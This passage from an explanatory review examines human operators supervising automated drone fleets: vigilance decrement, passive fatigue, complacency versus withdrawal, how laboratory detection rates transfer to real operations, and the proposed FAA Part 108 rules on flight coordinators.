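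Experiments are harder to compare because researchers define management by exception differently. Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi (2009), in *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio*, tested consent and exception with different numbers of vehicles per operator. They describe consent as the operator selecting the task and exception as the computer selecting it, so the two conditions differ in who makes the choice as well as in what happens if the operator does not respond. The MAUVE experiment did not compare exception with consent, because the super-active version changed who armed and fired the weapons, and no other version asked participants to approve a strike that the computer would then carry out.

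A controlled test would give every participant the same proposals, display and time to respond. For half of them, the automation would act if they did nothing, and for the other half it would wait. More wrong actions would still go ahead in the first group, for the reason given in the earlier example, so the researchers would also need to compare how often participants in each group looked at the proposals.

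Such a study would need far more people than the MAUVE experiment had. If each participant faces one wrong action, the number needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of wrong actions that go ahead in the two groups. The constant 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

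| Wrong actions that go ahead without a veto design | Wrong actions that go ahead with one | Participants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 59 |
| 11% | 22% | 173 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |

The middle row uses the MAUVE results for the busier session, in which the passive group had one wrong target in nine nominal cancellations and the super-active group had two in nine. Confirming a difference of that size would require about 346 people, or 173 per group, whereas MAUVE had six. If each participant had three cancellations and every error were independent, about 58 people per group could be enough. One person's errors are unlikely to be independent, so the requirement would be between 58 and 173 per group.

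Mitchell and colleagues said that their participants had not trained enough to count as experts and that more training could change the results significantly. They recommended repeating the experiment with better-trained participants.

Eye tracking would make a smaller study more useful. A MAUVE session contains at most a few cancelled targets but up to 38 veto boxes. For each box, researchers could record whether the participant looked at it and at the orders before the countdown ended. Ten participants would provide up to 380 chances to observe checking, compared with about 30 to observe an error. If people looked at fewer boxes as the session went on, even when they had nothing else to do, that would be much better evidence of complacency than one extra wrong target.

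## Long shifts with little to do

Most of the experiments described so far kept participants fairly busy for an hour or less. Hart's (2010) MIT master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, describes real missions with uncrewed aircraft as lasting 8 to 12 hours with a low workload. An operator who misses a failure on a shift like that usually had time to look, so overload is an unlikely explanation. The operator may have been complacent, but may also have been tired, bored or doing something else, such as reading.

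### Predictions for a quiet watch

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research, traces the first major laboratory studies of the decrement to Mackworth in 1948. Mackworth found that people became less likely to detect brief targets the longer they kept watch. Most of the decline usually comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes.

The psychologist Joel Warm and his colleagues attributed the decline in detection to the effort of keeping watch, which they argued is hard work even when it looks easy and uses up a limited supply of mental resources. If so, detection should fall most on difficult tasks, or when a poor aid leaves more of the work to the operator. Grier et al. (2003) cite evidence that absent-minded people do as well as others on a standard vigilance task but find it more mentally demanding, apparently because they have to work harder to keep up.

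Research on fatigue suggests, by contrast, that dependence on automation should rise during a long shift. Tired people may lower their standards to save effort, and an easy way to do that is to accept whatever the computer recommends. In driving simulators, fatigued drivers were more likely to switch on the automation.

Operators could also save effort by leaving some tasks undone. Each hypothetical operator below receives 60 recommendations about whether to authorise a strike, 52 of them right and eight wrong. The automation waits for approval, and a picture the operator never opens counts as a failure.

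| Operator | Pictures opened | Recommendations accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 60 | 52 (87%) | 56 (93%) |
| Checks everything but makes more mistakes | 60 | 46 (77%) | 46 (77%) |
| Accepts everything | 60 | 60 (100%) | 52 (87%) |
| Judges well but skips half the pictures | 30 | 26 (43%) | 28 (47%) |

All three tired operators make fewer correct decisions than the fresh one, but only the one who accepts everything the aid suggests has come to rely on it more. That operator also makes the most correct decisions of the three, because the aid is usually right.

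Even a simple fall in detection can have two causes, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out. The observer may have become worse at telling signals from other events (lower sensitivity) or may want more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). The usual measure of sensitivity is:

*d′* = *z*(share of signals reported) − *z*(share of non-signals reported)

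Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose an observer at first reports 84% of signals and mistakenly reports 16% of non-signals, which gives a *d′* of 2. An hour later, the observer reports 69% of signals. If the share of non-signals reported has also fallen, to 7%, *d′* is still 2 and only the criterion has changed. If that share is still 16%, *d′* has dropped to 1.5.

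Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, found that observers in a laboratory attention task adopted a stricter criterion over time but did not become less sensitive. An observer with a stricter criterion can still tell a signal from a non-signal but reports fewer doubtful signals. This may be sensible if signals have turned out to be rare, though it may also be a kind of complacency if missing one would do serious harm.

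### Two hours with four aircraft

Researchers at the University of Central Florida and the Air Force Research Laboratory tested the predictions about attention and effort in an experiment published in 2019. They used the two-hour version of ALOA, in which participants count diamonds in some pictures and tell enemy tanks from friendly ones in others. The 131 participants were psychology students with an average age of 20, and each supervised four aircraft after about an hour of training.

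The automation allocated and routed the aircraft without error. It also recommended an answer for each of 60 diamond pictures and 60 tank pictures, and waited for the student to confirm or change it. These recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for 67 students and 60% for the other 64. On each task, a student in the first group received about eight wrong recommendations and a student in the second about 24.

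The students rated their workload low, at 32 out of 100 with the better aid and 40 with the worse one. But their engagement with the task, which covers energy, motivation and alertness, fell by 1.3 standard deviations over the session. Their distress did not rise, although it often does in vigilance experiments. The researchers call this state passive fatigue, which comes from boredom and having too little to do.

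The next table shows the change in accuracy from the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean students were less accurate, and a dagger marks a statistically significant change.

| Minutes | Tanks, 60% aid | Tanks, 86.7% aid | Diamonds, 60% aid | Diamonds, 86.7% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.29 | −0.79† | −0.95† | −0.49† |
| 30–45 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.37† |
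| 45–60 | −0.62† | −0.09 | −1.05† | −0.81† |
| 60–75 | −0.53† | −0.47† | −0.40† | −0.07 |
| 75–90 | −1.04† | −1.02† | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 90–105 | −1.99† | −0.37 | −0.39† | 0.18 |
| 105–120 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.28† |

The longest decline was on the tanks, the harder task, among students with the worse aid. This fits Warm's theory, but the timing does not, because accuracy in that group held up for 45 minutes, and most of the decline usually appears well before then. The researchers suggest that the decline came late because the light workload used up the students' mental resources slowly. Switching between kinds of task may also have given some of those resources time to recover.

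In the last 15 minutes, accuracy returned to its starting level or above. The students could see on the map that the aircraft were nearing the end of their routes, which may have encouraged a final effort. Since the students recovered without a rest, exhaustion alone is unlikely to explain the earlier decline, and some of them had probably stopped trying as hard.

Differences in how hard the pictures were may explain some of the ups and downs. Each 15-minute period had only seven to nine pictures of each kind, so one hard picture could noticeably lower the average. Both groups did worse on the diamonds at 15–30 and 45–60 minutes, and on the tanks at 75–90. If everyone saw the pictures in the same order, hard pictures could have caused these shared dips and easy ones the final recovery. The large drop at 90–105 minutes is harder to explain this way because it was much smaller with the better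 aid. However, the aid's reliability also varied slightly from period to period.

Students accepted far more recommendations from the more reliable aid, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts. The aid's reliability explained about 75% of the variation between students in how much they depended on it during the diamond task, and about 62% during the tank task.

As the students grew tired, their dependence on the aids fell for the tanks, most sharply with the worse aid, and showed no clear trend for the diamonds. Students tended to accept too many recommendations at the start and too few at the end, relative to how often the aids were right.

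This is surprising, because confirming the computer's answer would have saved effort on a difficult task. The researchers suggest that students came to see evaluating the advice as one more task and stopped doing it, relying on their own judgement instead. Students with the worse aid may also have learned that its advice was of little use. That would explain the decline less well for students with the better aid, which made a mistake on the tanks only about once every 15 minutes.

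After about 45 minutes, students also left more pictures unopened, to a similar extent in both groups. If these were counted as recommendations not accepted, they would also have lowered measured dependence.

The students' feelings at the end of the session, including how engaged they felt, did not predict how much they had depended on the aid's advice in the second hour. The researchers also report that low engagement and high distress went with more unopened pictures, but their regression coefficients for the two are both negative. The coefficients should have opposite signs, so the direction of one of the effects is uncertain.

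The published results combine the aid's right and wrong recommendations, so they do not show whether students accepted more of its errors over time.

### Four hours at MIT

Hart made the quiet shift longer and gave participants something else to do. She used a slower version of OPS-USERS, the MIT simulation in which one person supervises four uncrewed vehicles with help from a planner. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map. Participants had four hours to find four targets, and a new target became available each hour. The planner prompted them to consider a new schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

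Thirty-nine people took part, but software failures spoiled the data from nine. The remaining 30 had an average age of 23, and 43% had military experience. They sat in groups of three, each with a separate mission, and could talk, eat, read, use their phones or browse the internet on a second screen. Each received $125, and the best performer won a $250 gift card.

Hart filmed the sessions and classified how participants spent their time:

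- 34% in directed attention, when they appeared to be focused on the simulation;
- 22% in divided attention, when they watched it while doing something else, such as eating;
- 44% distracted, when they were not paying attention to it at all.

Directed attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. Attention was measured from camera footage, so someone staring at the map while daydreaming would have counted as focused.

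Participants also made work for themselves. The mission required less than 2% of their time, but they were busy for 11.4% of it on average, regardless of how often the planner prompted them. They created extra searches and re-planned without being asked. Those who were busier found and destroyed targets faster, but each extra percentage point of busy time was associated with a drop of 0.64 percentage points in the time that vehicles tracked known targets. Hart attributes the drop to participants interrupting automation that tracked better when left alone. The same people could therefore neglect the automation for part of the shift and interfere with it too much at other times.

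Performance varied widely. Five people destroyed neither of the two hostile targets, while more than a third destroyed both. Compared with the earlier ten-minute sessions, the quiet mission produced both the best and the worst scores, and Hart concludes that low workload does not necessarily harm performance. The comparison is rough because the shorter mission had ten targets, five of them hostile. With only two hostile targets in four hours, luck could also have greatly affected a person's score.

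### What the best performers did

The winner focused on the simulation 75% of the time and was distracted for only 12%. The runner-up spent much of the session debating politics with another participant. During the debate he turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour, and he scored almost as well as the winner.

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, appear to report the same experiment as Hart. They conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently, and note that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. They report that the second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of the session, whereas Hart's figure is 37%.

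The data do not support MIT News's stronger claim that operators were less bored and performed better with a little distraction. Hart did not assign people to be distracted or not, and those who paid more attention tended to do better, although the correlation was modest (0.37, *p* = 0.056). The people who did worst at destroying hostile targets were distracted 56% of the time, compared with 41% for those who did best.

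Still, the total time operators spent distracted was a poor predictor of their overall performance. Hart's eight top performers were distracted for 41% of the time on average, and the other 22 for about 45%. Two of the eight were distracted for around 70% of the time. Performance may have depended more on when operators looked than on how long they looked.

If the second-best performer had spaced his looks evenly, they would have been 86 seconds apart, and he would have looked 43 seconds after a new event on average. That delay matters little in Hart's mission, where a vehicle needs almost an hour to cross the map. In ALOA, where a tank picture times out after 20 seconds, the same habit would give him only a 23% chance of looking while the picture was available (20 ÷ 86). He was probably checking about as often as Hart's mission warranted, so his distraction was not clearly complacency, but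 the same behaviour could be dangerously complacent on a faster mission.

In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (2012), Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to encourage this kind of switching. Nine MIT students each did two four-hour sessions. In one session, chimes reminded them to look at the screen, and the number of chimes rose and fell in a regular cycle.

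The chimes did not improve performance overall. The students were distracted only 12% of the time, so they had little need for reminders, and some found the chimes confusing when they were already working. The most distracted student seemed to follow the chimes, and he scored above the group average with them and below it without them. But his own score was lower in the session with the chimes, which was also his first, so this is weak evidence that they helped.

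The difference between 44% distraction in Hart's experiment and 12% in this one shows how much people vary in their response to nearly the same quiet task. Mkrtchyan and colleagues note that their students were not very prone to boredom. The students also received $400 for the two sessions, which may have made them more conscientious. With only nine participants, another group could easily have had a different average.

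### Giving the operator something to do

The extra work that people at MIT created for themselves suggests that they disliked watching passively. Two earlier experiments provide more direct evidence that having something to do can help. Gunn and colleagues (2005) had participants watch for threat warnings during a simulated target search that lasted just over 32 minutes, and detection declined. In a follow-up, Parsons and colleagues (2007) let participants use the mouse to destroy the threats they detected, and detection no longer declined.

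A designer could therefore try giving operators a useful action to take after each detection, which is different from simply adding work. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) tested adding a second task, in which soldiers kept an aircraft's camera on a target while they watched a map for changes and threats. They found no clear benefit from the second task or from a short exposure to bright light, but the comparison groups had only five to ten people each.

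Before trying these remedies, the same 22 soldiers had watched the map for two hours with four events a minute and for two hours with 19. At the slower rate, their accuracy fell from about 92% in the first 15 minutes to 88% in the next 15, and then stayed near 80%. At the faster rate, it averaged about 91% and did not decline significantly. The overall test comparing the two rates over time was not significant, so the difference between them is uncertain.

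The soldiers had no automated advice to accept, so their decline at the slower rate cannot have come from depending on it too much. Their decline also began much sooner than the Florida students' decline on the tanks. The students had more varied tasks, which may have helped them stay alert longer, but the experiments also differed in many other ways.

### Complacency or withdrawal

The experiments offer more evidence that operators withdraw from the task as a whole than that they grow more willing to accept the automation's advice. As time went on, the Florida students skipped more pictures and accepted fewer recommendations about tanks. At MIT, people turned away from the whole simulation, including the parts that needed their approval. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes a similar pattern in automated cars, where drivers whose vigilance has declined tend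 to turn to other activities.

Withdrawal can include complacency. Someone who stops watching an automated system because it has worked well so far, when the stakes still justify watching, is complacent even if they never accept a wrong recommendation. But the automation made no routing errors for the Florida students to catch, and Hart did not plant bad schedules for her participants to approve, so neither experiment can show whether boredom makes people miss failures in automation they are supposed to monitor. Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic control experiment comes closer, since participants who were more tired than usual resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation missed.

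To find out whether bored operators also become less critical, researchers would need to measure how often operators accept a wrong recommendation after opening it, in each hour of the shift. They would also need an unaided group for comparison.

The Florida result may also depend on management by consent, which required students to act in order to accept advice. Suppose a tired operator leaves 15 of 60 pictures unopened, and the aid is wrong about two of them. Under management by consent, all 15 decisions go unmade and measured dependence falls. Under management by exception, the automation carries out all 15 recommendations, including the two wrong ones, so the records would look like complete dependence on the automation even though the operator had withdrawn no further.

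## Whether the findings carry over to real operations

A company that wants one person to supervise 20 delivery drones could use the laboratory results in several ways. It could rely on the direction of an effect, such as the finding that people accept more of an aid's errors when the aid is usually right. It could use the size of that effect to estimate how many more errors its own staff would accept. Or it could copy a failure-detection rate from an experiment into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

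The direction of an effect is the most likely to carry over, because it requires only that the same cause is at work. In the convoy experiment, showing people the reason for a route change reduced wrong acceptances from 54% to 19%. Suppose trained supervisors would accept 10% of wrong routes without the reason and 5% with it. The direction would be the same, but the reduction would be five percentage points instead of 35, and neither laboratory rate would apply to the supervisors.

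The effect of adding aircraft can even reverse, depending on how busy the supervisor already is. More aircraft might make a bored supervisor on a very quiet watch more attentive, but would overload one on a busy watch. A company therefore cannot use an experiment that compares two aircraft with four during a busy half-hour to predict what will happen when its supervisors go from 10 quiet drones to 20.

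Detection rates are the hardest result to carry over to real operations. Suppose each drone has one fault per 10,000 flight hours, and its onboard automation handles 99% of faults, leaving the rest to the supervisor. In 10 million flight hours, the fleet would have 1,000 faults, and the supervisors would have to catch ten.

| Assumed share of these faults that supervisors miss | Basis for the assumption | Faults that nobody handles in 10 million flight hours |
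|---|---|---|
| 5% | Optimistic guess | 0.5 |
| 66% | Sibley and colleagues' result for a single miss by a search aid | 6.6 |
| 100% | No credit for the supervisor | 10 |

Using the optimistic guess instead of the laboratory figure makes the operation look 13 times as safe. But the laboratory figure comes from people who watched search feeds for 40 minutes, so it may be just as wrong when applied to noticing a drone's failing motor.

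The figure in the last row doesn't depend on an experiment. If ten unhandled faults in 10 million hours is acceptable, the company can leave the supervisor out of the calculation. Otherwise, it has to test its own supervisors on the kinds of fault that its onboard automation misses. People may also find these faults harder than average to detect, especially if the display uses the same faulty sensor as the automation.

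### How laboratories differ from workplaces

*Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (Adams, Uriarte, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) reviewed about 100 papers for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and found no field studies in which people flew aircraft on missions like those planned for real operations. Participants generally had neither an FAA remote pilot certificate nor any other aviation experience. Most of the simulations did not model aircraft control realistically, and their displays and algorithms had not been proven in field tests.

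The table compares typical experiments with supervisory work. "Too high" means that the laboratory probably overstates how many failures working supervisors would detect.

| | Laboratory | Real work | Probable error in the laboratory's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Mostly students | Experienced staff | Uncertain |
| Training | Often an hour or two | Usually longer | Too low |
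| Session length | Minutes to a few hours | Shifts of eight hours or more | Too high |
| Speed | Up to about four times real time | Real time | Too low if participants run short of time, too high if real work is dull |
| Failures | Often several an hour | Possibly one in dozens of shifts | Too high |
| Stakes | Points or a small prize | Aircraft, injuries and jobs | Probably too low |
| Teamwork | Usually one person alone | Often colleagues nearby | Uncertain |

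Someone who has supervised hundreds of flights knows what a normal one looks like, and so has a better chance than a student of recognising an odd one. But most of those flights will have gone well, so the same person may have stopped expecting faults and be less likely than a student to look for them.

Longer training should prevent misses that come from not understanding the system. The MAUVE participants at MIT had only 90 to 120 minutes of training, and some of their errors may have been beginners' mistakes. The process-control experiment with missed alarms showed that the content of the training matters as well as its length.

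Short sessions give people less time to withdraw from the task. Participants can also look forward to the end, which may explain the Florida students' late recovery. A supervisor two hours into an eight-hour shift is too far from the end to be encouraged by it.

MAUVE ran about four times faster than real time, so a participant could see 38 veto boxes in half an hour, or one every 47 seconds. In real time, they would appear about every three minutes. A real supervisor would have more time to examine each box, but also more time to get bored and turn to something else. Speeding up the simulation therefore exaggerates overload and hides some of the effects of long periods with little to do.

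The frequency of failures probably causes the largest bias, because laboratory participants get far more reminders that automation can fail.

Real supervisors should be more careful than laboratory participants, because a miss could injure someone. But if a company judges supervisors by the number of deliveries they complete, one who keeps holding drones back to investigate small oddities may look like a poor employee. Laboratory participants don't have this worry, and knowing that a researcher is recording what they do may make them check more than they would on an ordinary shift.

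Colleagues can catch each other's misses, but only if they keep looking. Suppose one supervisor misses 30% of faults. If a second supervisor also misses 30%, for unrelated reasons, the pair will miss 9%. If both overlook the same faults because the display hides them, the pair will still miss 30%. If each relaxes because the other is watching, and each then misses 60%, still for unrelated reasons, the pair will miss 36%, compared with 30% for one careful supervisor working alone.

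The tasks also differ. Most of the experiments that Adams and colleagues reviewed involved surveillance, reconnaissance, search and identifying targets. A delivery supervisor may never need to tell a friendly tank from an enemy one, but may need to decide whether a drone with a weak battery can still reach its landing site. A safety case also needs the probability of an accident, which can't be calculated from trust ratings. Few of the experiments measured collisions, lost aircraft or airspace violations, and many relied on participants' own ratings of workload, trust and awareness.

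Because these biases shift the laboratory detection rate in opposite directions, a company cannot treat it as a cautious estimate of the rate in real operations. A student with little training might be worse than a professional at detecting a fault that both are looking for, but better at detecting one that the professional has stopped expecting.

### Professionals and live systems

Experiments with professionals remove some of these differences. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect in professional operators using a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The operators did not show the expected trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure.

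Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns how people's performance suffers after a failure of automation that had been helping them. If extra automation makes no difference to routine work, the operators may never have come to depend on it, so a failure would affect them little. On this view, the result shows that the amount of automation had no effect in that control room, but leaves uncertain what would happen where automation takes over much of the work.

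The exchange matters for uncrewed aircraft because one person cannot supervise 20 of them without depending heavily on automation, which makes the supervisor's situation closer to the one the lumberjack effect describes. But the nuclear result is still a reason not to assume that a laboratory trade-off will appear in every workplace. Control-room staff have procedures, alarms and colleagues that a student at a desktop simulator lacks, and any of these could limit the damage when automation fails.

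Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed records from working American air traffic control centres of alerts that warned controllers when aircraft were coming too close together. Nearly half the alerts were false, yet the researchers found no evidence of a cry-wolf effect. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

This is better evidence about working life than a simulation can give, since the controllers had real aircraft to separate and had worked with false alerts for a long time. The false alerts did them little harm, but might do more to a drone supervisor. A controller follows the traffic on a radar display and can often see a conflict developing before any alert. Someone supervising 20 drones may learn of a motor fault only from the alert, and would then have to decide whether to believe it with no other information about the fault, as the student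 pilots in Illinois did. The study also compared centres as they were, so those with more false alerts may have differed in their traffic and staff too.

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) came closest to this subject in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*. They tested experienced operators of military uncrewed aircraft in a laboratory that imitated a control room. The participants in their first study were five men, all reserve soldiers on active duty with four to seven years' experience. The men had to monitor the health of several aircraft, with no cameras or missions to manage.

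At first, each man supervised five aircraft. The screen showed 13 health readings for one aircraft at a time, and he compared them with a paper list of normal values, which changed with the stage of flight. The researchers then changed the display to show all the aircraft at once and mark each reading as normal, slightly out of range or faulty.

| | Paper checklist, one aircraft on screen | Marked readings, all aircraft on screen |
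|---|---|---|
| Number of aircraft | 5 | 5, then 10 |
| Time to check one aircraft | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Detection of faults | Mostly late in the fault's development | Mostly early, after 5 seconds on average |
| Time to find the source of a fault | 13 minutes | No improvement |
| Time to notice an aircraft off its route | 3 minutes | No improvement |

An operator who used the paper checklist and took the five aircraft in turn would have returned to each one only every 25 minutes. A researcher who recorded only the late detections might have called these men complacent. But when the display marked faults, the same men found them within seconds, which supports Moray and Inagaki's point that the design can be to blame for missed signals. They also did as well with ten aircraft as with five.

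The men always used the paper checklist first, so practice may have helped them later. But the conditions were at least a month apart, and practice alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. Practice should also have helped them find the source of a fault or notice an aircraft off its route, but they got no faster at either.

The five-second figure presumably applies to faults that the display marked correctly, so it does not show what the operators would have done if the display had marked a failing engine as normal, which is the test of complacency. Such a test would have shown little with only five people, because even if all five had caught the error, a true miss rate of 45% would still have been plausible.

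After further changes to the display and more studies, Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator with a moderate level of automation could supervise up to 15 aircraft efficiently, but could control only three if control meant managing their missions and cameras. This fivefold difference between two jobs done by experts is probably larger than many differences between students and professionals. A company therefore needs to match the work before it tries to match the participants.

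Porat and colleagues also compared one operator with a team in charge of the same number of vehicles. The team generally did better, but the single operator did better when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped, because team members then had to spend time coordinating work that one person could keep in mind. These results concern mission performance, so they do not show whether a second person would notice automation failures that the first missed.

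### Research for civil operations

The review by Adams and colleagues was part of A26, a project by a group of universities called ASSURE (Alliance for System Safety of UAS through Research Excellence). The FAA wanted to know what limits one person's ability to supervise several aircraft in civil airspace. The project developed two cases in detail.

In the first case, one person in a climate-controlled room supervises up to 100 identical drones, each making its own delivery. The researchers assumed predictable weather, reliable communication and surroundings that seldom change, and focused on the flight between take-off and delivery. They listed 38 unexpected events and ten distractions that a supervisor might face. In the second case, one person supervises up to 11 aircraft of different types that must work together to fight a wildfire by starting fires along a ridge.

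The experiments in the review used between two and 20 vehicles, so a company that wanted to apply the results to 100 drones would have to extrapolate to five times the largest number tested. A trend can stop within a much smaller range, as when people collected no more objects with eight ground robots than with six.

ASSURE had planned a simulation with human participants, but in September 2021 it revised the project plan to drop the simulation and expand the computer modelling instead. Such a model represents the supervisor as someone who takes a certain time to notice an event, decide what to do and respond. It can show where tasks will pile up, and researchers can run it thousands of times with different numbers of drones. But it will show complacency only if the modeller has included it. For example, a simulated supervisor programmed to look at the display every 30 seconds will still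 do so after a year without faults.

The modelling can therefore help more with overload than with complacency. Adams and colleagues present its results as a guide for the human experiments that should follow, and say further questions need answers before the FAA can introduce substantial rules for one person supervising several aircraft.

NASA has also studied operators who share aircraft. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018), six pairs of people searched for and tracked vehicles with a shared group of simulated aircraft, with the partners responsible for neighbouring areas. They worked manually in one condition, and in another they had tools for choosing and handling the aircraft's cameras. In the third they used Playbook, which let them delegate a whole job, such as monitoring a road, with one command.

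Pairs with Playbook were more accurate overall and had the highest combined score, which gave important tasks more weight. This is encouraging for a supervisor who has to delegate routine work. However, the experiment measured accuracy and speed on the mission, not how often participants checked the tasks they delegated. As long as Playbook worked, participants could score well without checking on it.

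The participants were also an unusual group. All 12 were men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week, and each worked with a friend or co-worker. None had served in the military or flown an aircraft, crewed or uncrewed. Fern and colleagues chose gamers because frequent players tend to do well at such tasks, and they chose pairs who knew each other because the partners had to communicate. A company's newly hired supervisors might find the job harder than these participants did, though experienced ones might not.

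More recent work, including *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design*, still treats coordination as a drawback. Coordination matters for complacency because shared aircraft can go unwatched. Suppose two supervisors share 20 drones, and one hands over a drone with a slowly failing battery. The first stops watching it at once, while the second may assume it was working properly when it arrived. Assigning ten drones to each supervisor would avoid that gap, but the two could not then help each other when one is busy.

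### Ratios and rules in December 2026

The FAA's ordinary rules for small drones let one person fly only one aircraft at a time, but delivery companies fly more under individual waivers. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* to Zipline lets one pilot operate more than one drone and covers flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* to Wing also lifts the one-aircraft rule. The agricultural drone maker Hylio asked to have one pilot fly up to three drones of over 55 pounds (25 kg) at once, without a separate observer, and received the FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2024).

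A supervisor can have fewer aircraft in the air than the authorised maximum. A pilot with permission to fly 20 drones might have six in the air on a quiet morning and 20 at dinner time. To compare that job with an experiment, a researcher would need to know the usual number, the peak, and what the drones do without help. Supervising 20 drones that choose their own landing sites could be less work than supervising three that need approval for every action.

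The FAA intends to replace most of these individual permissions with Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond visual line of sight. The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) published the proposal on 7 August 2025 (FAA and TSA, 2025), and the final rule is due by 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the White House office that examines new regulations had been reviewing the final rule since 10 July. The requirements described below are those of the proposal, and the final rule may change them.

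The proposal sets no single ratio of aircraft to people. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"), the agency would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. Companies with higher-risk operations would need an operating certificate, a training programme and a formal safety management system. They would also need an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate.

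The flight coordinator does the job that the laboratory studies examine. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, Nilsson's (2025) summary of the proposal, a company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. The proposal also limits some companies' fleet sizes, but a limit of, say, 100 drones per company would not prevent one person from supervising all 100.

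Normal and emergency conditions test different weaknesses. In normal conditions, a coordinator with 20 drones might see a fault only once in 62 shifts, as in the earlier example, so the main danger is that they have stopped looking. In an emergency, such as a sudden storm, all 20 drones might need a decision at once. If each decision takes 15 seconds, the last drone waits almost five minutes, or almost 25 minutes if there are 100 drones. Being more attentive would not shorten that queue, but onboard automation could, for example by landing the drones without waiting for the coordinator.

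A company could therefore pass a test of how much work its coordinators can handle and still fail one of how well they stay attentive. A short, busy simulation would be a reasonable way to find out how many drones a coordinator can handle in a storm, but the company would learn little from it about the same coordinator's attention after 61 uneventful shifts.

Nilsson describes the proposal as moving responsibility for safe operation from the individual pilot to the company. This fits the experimental evidence that missed failures depend heavily on the display, the number of aircraft and the reliability of the automation, all of which the company controls. The only thing a coordinator controls is how carefully they watch.

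### Counting the failures that supervisors miss

As drone fleets grow, the companies running them could learn things that laboratory studies cannot show. *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Zipline wants to make up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson. Suppose each flight lasted 20 minutes. The fleet would fly about 43,000 hours a day and, at one fault per 10,000 hours, would have about four faults a day. Each supervisor would still see faults very rarely, but the company would have 59 within two weeks. If supervisors caught all 59, and each fault was the first its supervisor had faced, a true miss rate above 5% would be implausible.

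The faults that matter most would take much longer to collect. If onboard automation handled 99% of faults, only about one every 23 days would depend on the supervisor, and the company would need nearly four years to see 59. By then it would probably have changed the drones, the software and the display, so the early results might no longer apply.

Checking whether the findings carry over also requires a record of whether the supervisor noticed each failure. The proposed rule would require companies to report unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area, and damage of more than $500, along with each drone's flight hours. The FAA fact sheet does not list failures that a supervisor missed among the items to be reported.

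Suppose a drone's motor begins to fail and the drone lands itself in a car park. The company would report an unplanned landing whether the coordinator had been following the fault for ten minutes or looking at a phone. If the motor recovered and the drone completed its delivery, the coordinator's failure to notice the fault might not appear in the reports. Regulators could use these reports to calculate how often drones land unexpectedly, but not how often coordinators detect faults.

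Companies would hold some of the missing information, because the fact sheet also lists records they would have to keep, including mechanical problems and the names of the people assigned to each flight. By matching the two, a company could find out who was on duty during each fault. It would still need to log when the fault began, when the display first showed evidence of it, when the supervisor responded, and how many other aircraft needed attention at the time. Without that count, the company could not distinguish overload from complacency.

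Calculating a detection rate requires both the number of faults and the number of misses. According to the National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA, 2026), Zipline has asked the FAA to exempt its delivery operation from submitting service difficulty reports and summaries of mechanical interruptions. These reports describe equipment problems and could help an outside researcher estimate how many faults occurred, though they would not in themselves show whether a supervisor noticed them. NAAA commented on the request in December 2025.

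A company could occasionally show a supervisor a simulated fault during an ordinary shift, instead of waiting for a real one, and record whether and when the supervisor responded. The system would have to intercept the response before it reached a real drone. Some of the tests should imitate faults that trigger no alert, since responding to an alert is a different skill from noticing a fault without one.

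Adding one simulated fault every 20 shifts to real faults at the rate in the earlier example would make faults about four times as common. This is far closer to real conditions than a 40-minute experiment with two failures, which makes them 1,500 times as common. A company with 59 supervisors could test each of them once within about a month, which would give it more first failures to study than most of the experiments with professionals provided.

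Supervisors would soon know about the tests and might watch more carefully because of them. This would bias a laboratory result, but in a company that kept testing, the extra care would be part of normal working conditions, so the measured rate would apply for as long as the tests continued.
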